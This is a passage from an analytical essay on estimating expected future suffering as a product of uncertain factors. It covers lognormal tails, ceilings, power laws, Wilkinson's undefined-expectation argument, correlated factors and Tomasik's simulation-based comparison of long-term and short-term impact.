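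The mistake is easy to make because the ranges look consistent. They would be consistent if all four factors were always high or low together, as they might be if they depended on the same unknown fact, but independent factors are rarely all high at once. If the modeler split all five factors of the worked example this way, the total spread would fall from 2 to 1, the mean from 40,000 times the median to 14 times, and the share held by the worst 1 percent from 99 to 49 percent.

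Maccone recommends adding factors to the Drake equation, on the principle that more is better. In *Astrobiology, Resolution of the statistical Drake equation*, Mieli, Valli and Maccone (2023) likewise argue that the lognormal result becomes more correct as the number of factors grows, and they divide Drake's seven factors into 49. If the theorem's conditions hold, adding factors does bring the shape of the distribution closer to a lognormal. But it doesn't make the width correct, because the width depends on the spread of each factor and on whether the factors are independent.

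Splitting an estimate into factors can also make its distribution too wide. According to Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, people who estimate the Drake factors disagree about which requirements for life belong in the number of suitable planets and which belong in the chance that life arises on them. An author who defines "suitable" strictly should give a low number of suitable planets and a high chance of life. Published estimates of N span about 11 orders of magnitude. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew each factor at random from different authors' estimates and multiplied the results, the lower tail alone spanned more than 30. Some of that extra width may come from combining one author's strict definition of "suitable" with another author's low estimate of the chance of life, which counts the same obstacle twice.

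## Ceilings, power laws and other departures from the lognormal

A lognormal distribution can fit nearly all of a product's possible values and still give a badly wrong mean. The central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution, while expected suffering depends mostly on the far upper tail. In the main example, with a spread of 2, half of expected suffering comes from the worst two in a million scenarios. With only five factors, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the lognormal is accurate for scenarios that rare.

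### Why the middle is a poor guide to the mean

In *Random multiplicative processes*, a tutorial for physics students, Redner (1990) stresses that products of random quantities behave differently from sums. The average of a sum of many independent quantities is usually close to the most likely sum, but the average of a product can be far above the most likely product. A Clark University teaching page of the same name, based on the tutorial, has students multiply factors that are equally likely to be 2 or 1/2. With 20 factors, the most likely product is 1, but the mean is 1.25^20, or about 87. Products with at least 16 doublings supply 63 percent of that mean but occur in only 0.6 percent of trials.

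A student who simulated a hundred such products would probably see none of these large ones, and the average would come out too low. With more trials, the average jumps around as rare products appear, and it settles near the true value only after very many trials. The same problem affects anyone who estimates future suffering by drawing random values for each factor. In the main example, a run of 100,000 draws has about an 80 percent chance of missing the scenarios that contribute half of the mean.

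Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but it does not remove the difficulty. Young (2009), in *Large deviations*, a set of lecture notes, shows this with factors that equal either α or 1/α with equal chance. For N such factors, the true mean is

((α + 1/α) / 2)^N

and the lognormal with the same median and spread has the mean

exp(N (ln α)² / 2)

At α = 2 the two formulas nearly agree, because each factor multiplies the true mean by 1.25 and the lognormal's mean by 1.27. At α = 10 the figures are 5.05 and 14.2, and the gap compounds with every factor. Five factors that are each 10 or 1/10 can produce only six different totals:

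| Factors equal to 10 | Product | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 1/32 | 3,125 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 5/32 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 10/32 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10/32 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 5/32 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 1/32 | 0.0000003 |

The product's mean is about 3,280. Each factor has a spread of 1, so the product has a spread of 2.24. The matching lognormal has a mean of about 570,000, nearly six times the largest value the product can take.

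The lognormal closely matches the product's distribution in the middle but not in the upper tail. The product has an 18.8 percent chance of exceeding 100, compared with 18.6 percent under the lognormal. However, the lognormal also assigns a 1.3 percent chance to totals above 100,000, which cannot occur, and these totals account for 99.8 percent of its mean.

Factors without a strict maximum can lead to the same error. *Extreme deviations and applications* derives a formula for the far tail of a product of a few independent factors with the same thin-tailed distribution. For the product to reach an extreme value X, each of the n factors has to be close to the nth root of X, so the probability is roughly the chance that one factor reaches that root, raised to the nth power. Suppose each of five factors is the absolute value of a draw from a standard normal distribution. A product of 100,000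 then requires every factor to be about 10, which is ten standard deviations from zero. The probability is below one in 10^100, whereas the lognormal that matches the middle of the distribution gives about one in 600 million.

### Factors with an upper limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a toy model in which each factor has an upper limit. The value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. They use the model to argue that very good futures are rare, because one low factor makes the product low even when the other four are close to 1.

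The arithmetic is the same if the product represents suffering as a fraction of the worst total possible. About 82 percent of scenarios fall below 0.05, and only one in 1,300 exceeds 0.5. The median is 0.0094, the mean is 3.3 times that, and the worst possible case is 107 times the median. The worst 1 percent of scenarios account for 12 percent of expected suffering and the worst 5 percent account for 36 percent, both well below Baumann's thresholds for extreme outcome dominance.

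The lognormal with the same average logarithm and spread would mislead here too. Its mean is 0.082, more than twice the true figure, and half of that comes from values above 1. It also puts 46 percent of expected suffering in the worst 1 percent of scenarios.

The upper tail is short because each factor can't go far above its typical value. A factor equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 has a median of 0.5. It can be at most twice that median, but it can be a thousand or a million times smaller, so products of such factors cluster near zero.

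An upper limit alone doesn't have this effect. Suppose instead that each factor can range from a hundredth of its median to a hundred times its median, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The product of five such factors can reach 10^10 times its median, and its mean is about 150,000 times its median. The matching lognormal still overstates the mean, putting it at 47 million times the median, but the true distribution also has a long upper tail. So a modeler needs to know how far above the median each limit lies, as well as whether it exists.

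In the main example, the sentient share f is the only factor with its own strict upper limit, which is one. That limit is a thousand times the median of f, or three standard deviations above it on a log scale. Enforcing it lowers expected suffering by 24 percent if the modeler discards higher values of f, and by 15 percent if the modeler replaces them with one.

### A ceiling on the total

A ceiling on total suffering can matter much more. Suppose no future could contain more than about 32 trillion years of suffering, which is 10,000 times the median in the main example. Only 2.3 percent of scenarios in the lognormal exceed this amount. Discarding them lowers the mean from about 40,000 times the median to about 190 times, while moving them to the ceiling instead lowers it to about 410 times.

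The choice between discarding and moving depends on why the ceiling exists. Discarding makes sense if some combinations of factors are impossible and the modeler has no reason to replace them with other bad scenarios. Moving makes sense if a civilization could try to exceed the limit but would run out of resources there.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the median | Scenarios above it | Mean / median, higher totals discarded | Mean / median, higher totals moved to the ceiling |
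|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 7.5 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 190 | 410 |
| 1 million | 0.13% | 2,200 | 3,500 |
| 100 million | 1 in 32,000 | 11,000 | 14,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 26,000 | 29,000 |
| None | none | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Even a ceiling that only one scenario in 32,000 would reach cuts the mean by more than 60 percent. Expected suffering can still be concentrated in bad scenarios under a low ceiling. With the ceiling at 10,000 times the median, the worst 5 percent of scenarios hold more than 80 percent of expected suffering, whether the modeler discards totals above the ceiling or moves them down to it. The worst 1 percent hold 37 percent if the modeler discards those totals and 24 percent if the modeler moves them, compared with 99 percent in the original lognormal.

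These results also assume that the modeler is certain about the ceiling. Suppose the modeler gives a 99 percent chance to the ceiling of 10,000 times the median, with any higher total reduced to that level, and a 1 percent chance to there being no ceiling. The mean is then about 810 times the median, and half of it comes from the case with no ceiling.

### What physics can and cannot bound

The clearest limits on resources are physical, because a civilization from Earth can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy. Bostrom estimated that these resources could support 10^85 operations.

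The median budget in the main example is 10^36 operations, so this limit lies 49 orders of magnitude higher. Half of a lognormal's mean comes from values more than 10^(2.3 s²) times the median. The budget combines R and T and has a spread of only 1.4, so half of its mean comes from budgets above roughly 40,000 times the median, and a limit at 10^49 times the median has almost no effect on the mean. The limit would remove half of the mean only if the budget had a spread of about 4.6. A modeler who is unsure whether civilization will stay on Earth or fill everything within reach could have a spread that wide, and the physical limit would then largely determine the mean.

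Known physics places much weaker constraints on how much suffering a given amount of computation could produce. Landauer's limit does not set a maximum for the suffering density d, because nobody knows how many erasures an experience requires. The maximum intensity i is also unknown. If the intensity of an experience depends only on the physical state of the mind that has it, a mind of limited size and energy presumably has some worst possible state, but this argument does not establish how bad that state would be.

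A modeler might instead look for a limit in ethics, by assuming that further suffering adds less and less to the badness of an already terrible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think any meaningful limit of this kind is implausible. If a world were close to the limit, a view that counts good and bad things separately could imply that a small amount of good justifies adding a vast amount of suffering. They also argue that any dystopia could be made twice as bad by making it much larger or its suffering more intense. These arguments are about how to value suffering and don't settle how much of it could physically occur.

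### When one factor follows a power law

Power laws have heavier tails than the lognormal. If a quantity follows a power law with tail index α, the chance that it exceeds x falls as x^(−α). When α is 2, the quantity is a hundred times less likely to exceed 10x than x. If the power law starts at 1, its mean is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less.

A single such factor is enough to give the whole product a power-law tail. The result is known as Breiman's lemma, after the statistician Leo Breiman, who first stated it for indices between 0 and 1, according to *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024). Let X be a factor whose upper tail follows a power law with index α, and let Y be the product of all the other factors. For large x,

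P(XY > x) ≈ E(Y^α) × P(X > x)

If one factor, X, has a power-law tail with index α, and Y is the product of the other factors, then the total XY has the same tail index as X. Y only changes how likely a large total is. The version of this result in *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) requires X and Y to be independent and Y^(α+ε) to have a finite mean for some ε > 0, which means Y must have a thinner tail than X. Lognormal factors meet this condition because every power of a lognormal has a finite mean.

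For example, suppose intensity is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². Suppose also that Y, the product of the other factors, is either 1 or 10, with equal chance. The average of Y² is 50.5, so intensity times Y exceeds x with probability 50.5/x² for any x of at least 10. This product is 50.5 times as likely as intensity alone to exceed 100, but raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 still divides the probability by 100, as it does for intensity alone.

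Mathematicians have since weakened the condition. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) describes work in which Denisov and Zwart required only that the average of Y^α be finite. They had to add other assumptions, including that large values of Y become negligibly rare compared with large values of X. *Asymptotics of randomly weighted sums without moment conditions of random weights* (2026) includes a case in which that average is infinite. When two factors both follow power laws, the product has the index of the heavier tail. If both have an index of 2 and start at 1, their product exceeds x with probability (1 + 2 ln x)/x², which falls slightly more slowly than 1/x².

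A power-law factor does not always raise expected suffering by much. Suppose intensity in the main example follows a power law with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, while the other four factors stay lognormal. Average intensity rises from 2.6 to 3, so expected suffering rises by only about 16 percent. The total follows the power law closely only above roughly a trillion times the median, a level reached in about one scenario in a billion. At less extreme levels, the wide lognormal factors still shape the distribution.

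The index matters most when it is close to 1. At 1.1 the average intensity is 11, at 1.01 it is 101, and at 1 or below it is infinite, which makes expected suffering infinite regardless of the other factors. Nobody can measure how intensely minds that do not exist yet would suffer, so nobody can tell an index of 1.01 from one of 0.99. Using a power law for i without a maximum is therefore a much stronger assumption than using a lognormal with a wide spread.

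### Growth with a floor or an inflow

Power laws can also arise when none of the factors follows one. Repeated multiplication produces them if something prevents the quantity from shrinking toward zero.

Young gives the example of a stock that each year has a 3/8 chance of doubling and a 5/8 chance of halving. Its expected value grows by a factor of 17/16 per year and reaches about 6.2 times the starting price after 30 years. But the chance of doing at least that well is only 2.6 percent, and the chance of at least breaking even is 11 percent. If nothing else affects the stock's price, it becomes approximately lognormal, with a falling median and a growing spread.

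Now suppose the price can never go below its starting level, so a halving there leaves it unchanged. Falls that would have carried the price toward zero now keep it near this floor, from which it can repeatedly rise. The distribution eventually settles down, and the price is then at least 2^n times the floor with probability 0.6^n, where 0.6 is the chance of doubling divided by the chance of halving. In *Proportional Growth*, Jelenković (2007) derives this kind of result for multiplication with a lower barrier. Since each further doubling lowers the probability by the same proportion, the long-run distribution is a power law with an index of about 0.74 and an infinite mean.

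A harmful practice could follow a similar pattern if it usually declined but people always restarted it on a small scale. An inflow has much the same effect as a floor. The general equation is

S(t+1) = A × S(t) + B

where S is now the size of the practice at a given time, A is a random growth factor, and B is what newly begins in each period. *A classification of the natural and social distributions Part 2* (2016) traces the general version to Champernowne (1953) and Kesten (1973), and such models are often called Kesten processes. The inflow can be small: Nakao (1998), in *Asymptotic power law of moments in a random multiplicative process*, calls it well known that even weak additive noise produces a power law.

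The quantity must tend to shrink when there is no inflow. *Generalised central limit theorems for growth rate distribution of complex systems* (2013) expresses this as the condition that the average of log A be below zero, and gives the tail index as the positive α for which

E(A^α) = 1

For the stock, this equation becomes (3/8) × 2^α + (5/8) × 2^(−α) = 1, which again gives an index of 0.74. If A is instead equally likely to be g or zero, the index is log 2 / log g. A practice that either grows by half or collapses in each period has an index of 1.7, while one that either triples or collapses has 0.63. The long-run mean is infinite whenever the average growth factor is at least 1, even though the practice would usually shrink without the inflow.

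These indices describe a process that has run for an unlimited time. After 30 years the stock can have grown by at most a factor of 2^30, so every average is still finite. A practice that keeps tripling will also eventually run out of resources. The power law holds over a limited range, whose length depends on how long the process has run and how large the quantity can get.

### Wilkinson's argument that the expected value is undefined

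Models of births and deaths can also produce a heavy tail, and Wilkinson (2026) applies one to civilization in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. The paper examines three assumptions that many philosophers accept together: that the moral value of a life does not depend on when or where it is lived, that the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value. Wilkinson argues that, on these assumptions, every option we ever face may have an undefined expected value, so that none is better than any other.

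An expected value can be undefined even when every possible outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n/n if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. The probability of taking n tosses is 1/2^n, so the contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. The gains alone add up to infinity, as do the losses, and adding the terms in a different order can give any total.

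One could argue that giving such a game, played with real lives at stake, a probability of exactly zero is overconfident, and that any chance above zero would make the whole future's expected value undefined. Wilkinson finds this argument unconvincing, because we may know enough to rule out one bizarre gamble, and relies instead on a model of how civilization might spread.

In the model, life forms clusters that eventually become isolated from one another, because the expansion of space carries them too far apart for even light to cross between them. Each cluster can die out or found new ones, independently of the rest, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. Total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters exist, added together. The average value of a cluster-year might be positive or negative. Wilkinson replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler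 one, the Aquila game, whose probability density at value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5)

for positive constants a and b. The chance of a total beyond v, in either direction, falls only as the square root of v, so an outcome a hundred times larger is just ten times less likely. This is a power law with an index of 0.5. The positive and negative halves each contribute an infinite amount, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

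A process of births and deaths has the Aquila game's tail only if the two rates are exactly equal. If deaths are more frequent, the expected number of cluster-years is finite. If births are more frequent, the clusters have some chance of never dying out, which would make the total infinite, and Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside. A modeler who is unsure of the rates can still get an infinite mean, because the rates might be almost equal.

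A factor model of suffering does not subtract happiness, so the same clusters would make the expected total infinite rather than undefined. This leads to a similar problem, because the expected total would still be infinite after a choice that prevents a billion years of suffering.

### A proposed repair and its costs

One way to make comparisons possible again is to give extreme outcomes less weight. If a person values each outcome by the cube root of its size, keeping the sign, the Aquila game has an expected utility of zero. Wilkinson argues that this departure from ordinary expected value is unnecessary.

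Earlier extensions of expected value theory still cannot evaluate some options. Relative Expectation Theory compares two options by lining up their outcomes from worst to best and averaging the differences. It implies that saving a child's life today improves a future that is otherwise an Aquila game, but it cannot compare options that change the probability of human survival. Weak Expectation Theory values an option by the level at which its average result would settle over many repetitions, so it cannot value an Aquila game, whose average never settles.

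Wilkinson's proposal, Invariant Value Theory, removes an equal share ε of the probability from each end of the distribution, calculates the mean of the rest, and then lets ε shrink toward zero:

IV = lim (ε → 0) ∫ v(P) dP, for P from ε to 1 − ε

Here v(P) is the outcome a fraction P of the way from the worst to the best. The two sides of the Aquila game cancel at every stage, so its value is zero. An extended version applies the same limit to the difference between two options. It can compare options that improve the present, alter the chance of survival, change whether future lives are likely to be good, or do all three at once. It can also compare two futures with infinite expected suffering, and it ranks the one with the lower chance of entering the heavy tail as better.

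The extended theory violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same chance of some third option should not change which is better. Wilkinson replies that no theory can keep Independence without giving up another plausible principle. A critic could object to trimming equal shares from both ends, since trimming one end faster than the other would give different answers. Wilkinson answers that only equal trimming gives every symmetric gamble the value at its center.

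A harder consequence to accept is that, if the future resembles an Aquila game skewed toward good outcomes, any increase in the chance of survival, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. In a model of suffering, any reduction in the chance of outcomes in the heavy tail would likewise outweigh any finite relief of present suffering. Wilkinson expects every faithful extension of expected value theory to have this implication, and concedes that even the repaired theory might fail under more complicated models of the future.

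### The reply from physical limits

One objection is that civilization cannot grow forever. Wilkinson accepts that this may be true but denies that we know it, and adds that the Aquila game assigns zero probability to infinite survival. Another objection is that some physical event might destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that such events might be impossible, and that even a small chance that they are impossible leaves the overall distribution with the same heavy tail.

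The physical objection is stronger than this response suggests. Wilkinson uses the accelerating expansion of space to explain why clusters become isolated, but the same expansion limits how much matter humanity can ever reach. The number of cluster-years could be unlimited only if a civilization found a way around that limit. Wilkinson mentions creating "baby universes", which some physicists consider possible, but this is far more speculative than the cosmology behind the isolation of clusters. The argument still works, however, if there is even a small probability that a civilization could get around the limit.

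Any definite limit on total suffering makes the mean finite, but not necessarily informative. Suppose total suffering exceeds x with probability 1/√x, for x of at least 1 unit, and the modeler replaces every value above a limit L with L. The mean is then 2√L − 1. With a limit of 10^20 units it is about 2 × 10^10, and with a limit of 10^40 it is about 2 × 10^20. The mean depends almost entirely on the limit, and published estimates of what a civilization could compute differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

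If the modeler also gives any nonzero probability to there being no limit, the mean is infinite again. Physical limits therefore keep the mean finite only if the modeler assigns a probability of exactly zero to unlimited growth or ignores possibilities whose probability is below some threshold. Wilkinson allows that people may assign zero to what they know to be false, and the remaining disagreement is over whether current cosmology lets us know that unlimited growth is impossible.

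## What happens when the factors depend on one another

The worked example treats its five factors as independent, so learning that one is high gives no reason to expect the others to be high. Extreme totals become more likely if the factors tend to rise together, and less likely if one tends to fall when another rises.

### How correlation changes the spread

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they vary together. For the logarithms of two factors, it is the correlation between them, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplied by both spreads. The squared spread of the total is the sum of the factors' squared spreads plus twice the covariance of every pair:

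s² = Σ s_j² + 2 Σ ρ_jk s_j s_k

Here ρ_jk is the correlation between the logarithms of factors j and k, and the second sum counts each pair once. In the worked example the squared spreads add up to 4, and the products of spreads for the ten pairs add up to 7.68. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, then

s² = 4 + 15.36 ρ

The table assumes that the five logarithms jointly follow a normal distribution.

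| Correlation of every pair | Spread of the total | Mean / median | Held by the worst 1% | Worst scenarios that hold half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.96 | 12 | 46% | 1.3% |
| −0.1 | 1.6 | 700 | 90% | 1 in 6,600 |
| 0 | 2 | 40,000 | 99% | 2 in a million |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 million | 99.9% | 3 in 100 million |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 8 billion | over 99.9% | 7 in a trillion |

The median total, 3.2 billion years, and the average of each factor are the same in every row. Only the correlation changes, yet the mean rises from about 2 trillion years at −0.1 to 3 × 10^19 years at 0.3. A change of less than 0.06 in the shared correlation changes the mean by a factor of ten, and nobody could estimate correlations between features of the far future that precisely.

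The figure of 8 billion is also too high because it depends on impossible values of the sentient share f. A share cannot exceed one, but f is typically about 45 in the scenarios that contribute most to that mean. With independent factors, discarding values of f above one lowered the mean by 24 percent. At a correlation of 0.3, it lowers the mean by 95 percent, to about 400 million times the median. Upper limits matter more when factors are positively correlated because several factors tend to approach their limits at once.

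Five factors cannot all have correlations below −0.25 with one another, because two factors that both tend to fall when a third rises will tend to rise and fall together.

### Causes that raise several factors at once

The values of whoever holds power could affect almost every factor. A civilization indifferent to digital minds might run more of them, never check whether they suffer, and continue the practice for longer. Suppose indifference and concern are equally likely, and that indifference makes f, the suffering density d and the duration T each ten times its median, while concern makes each a tenth of its median. The product of the three factors is then either 1,000 or 0.001 times the product of their medians, and its mean is about 500 times that product. If each factor were instead high or low independently, all three would be high only one time in eight, and the mean would be about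 129 times the product of the medians.

Law could have a similar effect. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers a future in which people own digital beings and may treat them however they like, as with software today. This would make sentient workers cheaper to use, which could raise f, and would remove protections that might have kept d and the intensity i low. Strong rights could lower all three, but they might also let digital beings multiply and gain a majority of votes.

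The resources a civilization controls, R, may depend on values as well. If the law lets anyone claim other star systems by arriving first, the people most willing to seize resources could control most of those systems. Those who worry most about creating suffering might settle little or no space. Large civilizations would then be more likely than small ones to have rulers who are indifferent to suffering.

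Hostility could raise the factors further than indifference could. Someone who threatens to create suffering to extract concessions has a reason to make the threatened suffering widespread and intense, so carrying out the threat would raise f, d and i together. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* gives threats as a specific way extreme outcomes could happen, but Baumann thinks it very unlikely that large-scale threats will be carried out.

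### Trade-offs that hold the total down

A fixed energy budget links R and T in the opposite direction. A civilization that computes twice as fast runs out of energy in half the time, so the product of R and T stays the same. In the worked example, knowing the budget exactly would cancel the uncertainties of R and T, reducing the total spread from 2 to 1.4 and the mean from 40,000 to 200 times the median. A modeler who is unsure of the budget should replace R × T with a single factor for the budget, with its own spread.

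The budget can also depend on how fast a civilization uses it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list one possible mistake in which future generations discount the future and use up resources quickly, when slower use would be more efficient. That would raise R but lower both T and the number of operations the resources could support.

A richer mind probably needs more computation. If a mind capable of suffering ten times as intensely needs ten times as many operations, i rises tenfold and d falls tenfold, leaving the product unchanged. The amount of detail simulated around a mind matters too. Tomasik points out that the computing power needed to simulate the whole human population could instead run about 7 billion simulations with one mind each, and that many short simulations could replace a single long one.

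These trade-offs can also undo an attempt to reduce suffering. Tomasik considers a simulated Earth whose inhabitants reduce wildlife to prevent wild animals from suffering. If a 10 percent reduction let the simulators run 10 percent more Earths, total wild-animal suffering would fall by only 1 percent. The problem is smaller if most of the computing goes to lifeless processes such as weather and groundwater. If those take 99 percent, halving the plant growth that animals depend on would save only about half a percent of the computing. Simulators who had run as many Earths as they needed might also use the savings for something else.

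### Is any pair independent?

Baumann does not argue that the proposed factors are independent. Even the degree of cooperation and the distribution of values seem related, since people with compatible values have less to fight about. Baumann also describes world states partly by how technologically capable a civilization is. Better technology could raise R by increasing efficiency, i by making new kinds of minds possible, and T by making institutions more stable.

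Independence is easiest to defend when one quantity is a fact about minds and the other is a fact about history. The number of operations needed to run a mind for a year should not depend on how long a regime lasts. But d combines that number with the proportion of time the mind spends suffering, and the regime's values could influence both that proportion and T. R and i are perhaps the least closely related of the five factors, but values and technology could affect both. So none of the ten pairs is clearly independent as a whole. A modeler can split d into its two parts to isolate the independent one, as long as the spreads of the parts combine to give the original spread.

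Survival is also related to the quality of a future. MacAskill, crediting an argument by Trammell, expects a world that needed saving from extinction to be worse than average, because it is more likely to be badly coordinated or poorly directed. Suppose half of possible worlds are careful, with a 99 percent chance of survival and one unit of suffering if they survive. The other half are reckless, with a 50 percent chance of survival and ten units of suffering if they survive. Worlds that survive without help contain about four units on average, while those that survive only because somebody prevents their extinction contain almost ten. Multiplying the increase in the chance of survival by the four-unit average would therefore give less than half of the expected suffering added by preventing extinction.

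### When correlation is good and when it is bad

MacAskill argues that making factors more correlated can greatly increase the expected value of the future without improving the average of any of them. In the earlier toy model with five uniform factors between 0 and 1, the mean is 1/32 if the factors are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, all five are the same number U, and the mean is

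E(U⁵) = 1/6

That is more than five times higher. The median also rises, from about 0.009 to 0.03, whereas correlation does not change the lognormal model's median.

A single decision-maker could therefore be better than many, even one who did somewhat worse on each factor. By the same arithmetic, someone whose results ranged from 0 to 0.72 on each factor would slightly beat five independent decision-makers whose results ranged from 0 to 1. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but urges caution, because centralized power has a terrible track record and most of the essay favors spreading power.

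The same mathematics applies if 1 is the worst value of each factor and the product measures suffering. Perfect correlation then raises expected suffering from 1/32 to 1/6 of the maximum, and raises the chance of exceeding half the maximum from about 0.08 percent to about 13 percent. Giving every decision to one person makes it more likely both that everything goes right and that everything goes wrong. The case for doing so is therefore much weaker for someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering.

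The best way to divide effort among the factors also depends on whether the aim is to raise the product or lower it. MacAskill notes that a fixed amount of improvement does more good when divided among equal independent factors than when concentrated on one. With five such factors that each average 0.5, adding 0.1 to one average raises the mean product from 0.0313 to 0.0375, while adding 0.02 to each raises it to 0.0380. The ranking reverses for suffering, where the aim is to lower the product. Subtracting 0.1 from one average lowers the mean to 0.0250, while subtracting 0.02 from each lowers it to 0.0255. The difference grows with larger changes, since reducing a single factor to zero eliminates the suffering.

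Surviving several existential risks resembles the problem of increasing value, because humanity has to avoid every one of them. Griffiths and co-authors at Princeton University worked out how best to divide resources to maximize a product of survival probabilities. They then tested 2,072 people on such decisions and found that participants responded appropriately to how much investment could reduce each risk. By contrast, bringing one factor to zero is enough to prevent suffering, though this might be much harder than making small improvements to all five.

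### Whether fixing one factor is worthwhile

A commenter on *No Easy Eutopia* objected that trying to improve a very fragile future would achieve little. If the future's value depends on many factors and people will get most of them wrong, correcting one still leaves a future worth almost nothing. Even a tenfold improvement, from 10^-10 to 10^-9 of the best possible value, is a tiny gain. The commenter argued that much more is at stake in worlds where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. The most useful work might then be to prevent a permanent dictatorship or similar disaster from disrupting such a world.

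MacAskill replied that the objection succeeds if there are 100 factors, but might not if there are five. Perfecting one of five independent uniform factors doubles the mean of their product from 1/32 to 1/16. With 100 factors, the mean also doubles, but only from about 8 × 10^-31 to 1.6 × 10^-30. MacAskill added that people could try to fix the last factor in worlds where all the others are already right, or could improve all the factors together.

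Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be, up from less than 1 percent in *What We Owe the Future*. The commenter could still be right, since most of that value could come from a minority of worlds that get nearly everything right.

The amount of suffering prevented by lowering one factor is proportional to the product of the others, so it is greatest when the other factors are high. Halving a factor in a future with 10^15 years of suffering prevents far more than halving it in a future with a billion. Positive correlation between the factors makes futures with extreme suffering more likely, but it may also make them harder to change. If hostile values have raised every factor, the people who hold those values will probably resist any attempt to lower one.

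### When the size of the future cancels out

Dependence can remove a factor from a comparison even when that factor is very important to the total. Tomasik gives an example that compares efforts to influence the far future with efforts to help beings alive now. In this example, advanced civilizations might run detailed simulations of planets like present-day Earth. The simulated people would think they were on the real Earth, but most simulations would probably end long before their inhabitants could settle space.

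Tomasik's symbols differ from those of the five-factor model:

- L is the expected impact of an action aimed at the far future, and S is the expected impact of one aimed at the short term.
- N is, as before, a civilization's average computing capacity in sent-years, and E is the amount of sentience on Earth over the next century or two.
- T is Tomasik's multiplier for influencing future digital rather than present biological sentience.
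- D is a discount for how much harder it is to affect the far future as intended.
- F is the fraction of advanced civilizations' computed sentience that belongs to detailed simulations of planets about to colonize space.

The probability of being on a real planet is E/(E + NF). Only people on a real planet can influence the N sent-years that follow, with impact N × T × D, while short-term help has an impact of E in either case. The ratio is therefore

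L/S = [E/(E + NF)] × (N × T × D)/E = T × D / (E/N + F)

If the future is vast, E/N is tiny compared with F, so the ratio is close to T × D / F. A larger N has two effects that cancel: it raises the stakes for people on a real planet, and it lowers the chance of being on one by increasing the number of simulated planets.

Tomasik guesses that T is 10^4, D is 10^-3 and F is 10^-6. D is the product of 0.1, because it is less certain that a long-term action will help rather than harm, and 0.01, for the chance that later generations or AI systems will override present choices. For F, he assumes that 10^-4 of future sentience goes to simulations of ancestors, and that 1 percent of those simulations cover the period just before space colonization. With these guesses, L/S is 10^7, so work on the far future is still ten million times as important.

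| N/E | L/S with no simulations | L/S with F = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| 10^6 | 10^7 | 5 × 10^6 |
| 10^12 | 10^13 | 10^7 |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | 10^7 |

The main objection is that F could be far below 10^-6. In *Summary*, an account of Teruji Thomas's working paper on simulations, Harris notes that the simulation argument can be no stronger than the belief that simulated people greatly outnumber others. Critics of Tomasik's estimate expect a vast civilization to use almost none of its resources to reconstruct the period before it settled space. They also doubt that anyone can guess what the simulators would want.

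F may also depend on N. The cancellation requires larger civilizations to run proportionally more simulated Earths, but simulations for research might reach a point where no more are useful. If each civilization runs k simulated Earths however large it becomes, F is kE/N, and

L/S = T × D × N / (E × (1 + k))

The size of the future then no longer cancels out. With a trillion simulated Earths per civilization and N/E at 10^30, Tomasik's values for T and D give a ratio of about 10^19 instead of 10^7.

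Tomasik replies to doubts about F by considering two cases, a negligible F and a moderate one. If F has a 99 percent chance of being zero and a 1 percent chance of being 10^-6, the average impact of short-term help is about a hundredth of what it would be if F were certainly 10^-6. This raises L/S only to about 10^9. The calculation assumes that a person's decision determines what all their copies do, so short-term help is repeated in every simulation.

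Someone who counts themselves as only one of the copies gets a very different answer. They have at least a 99 percent chance of being on a real planet with the whole future ahead, and the ratio is about 10^31 when N/E is 10^30. The two approaches disagree only when F is uncertain, so Tomasik's reply depends on accepting that one person can decide for every copy.

### Separate scenario classes

Tomasik's two cases are a simple example of an alternative to the single product. A modeler can divide futures into classes, estimate the factors separately for each, and add the results weighted by probability:

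E(S) = Σ p_k × E(S | class k)

S is again total suffering, and p_k is the probability of class k. The next table uses three invented classes, with R fixed at 10^30 operations per year and a single value for each of the other factors.

| Class | Probability | f | d | i | T (years) | Total suffering (years) | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds protected | 90% | 10^-3 | 3.2 × 10^-26 | 0.1 | 10^6 | 3.2 million | 2.8 million |
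| Minds neglected | 9.9% | 10^-2 | 3.2 × 10^-24 | 1 | 10^6 | 32 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Suffering intended | 0.1% | 10^-1 | 3.2 × 10^-23 | 100 | 10^7 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 3.2 trillion |

The mean is about 3.2 trillion years, and nearly all of it comes from the least likely class. Averaging each factor over the three classes and multiplying the averages gives only about 220 million years, roughly 15,000 times too low. That calculation mixes factors from different classes, so the third class's very high intensity is seldom combined with its high values of f, d and T.

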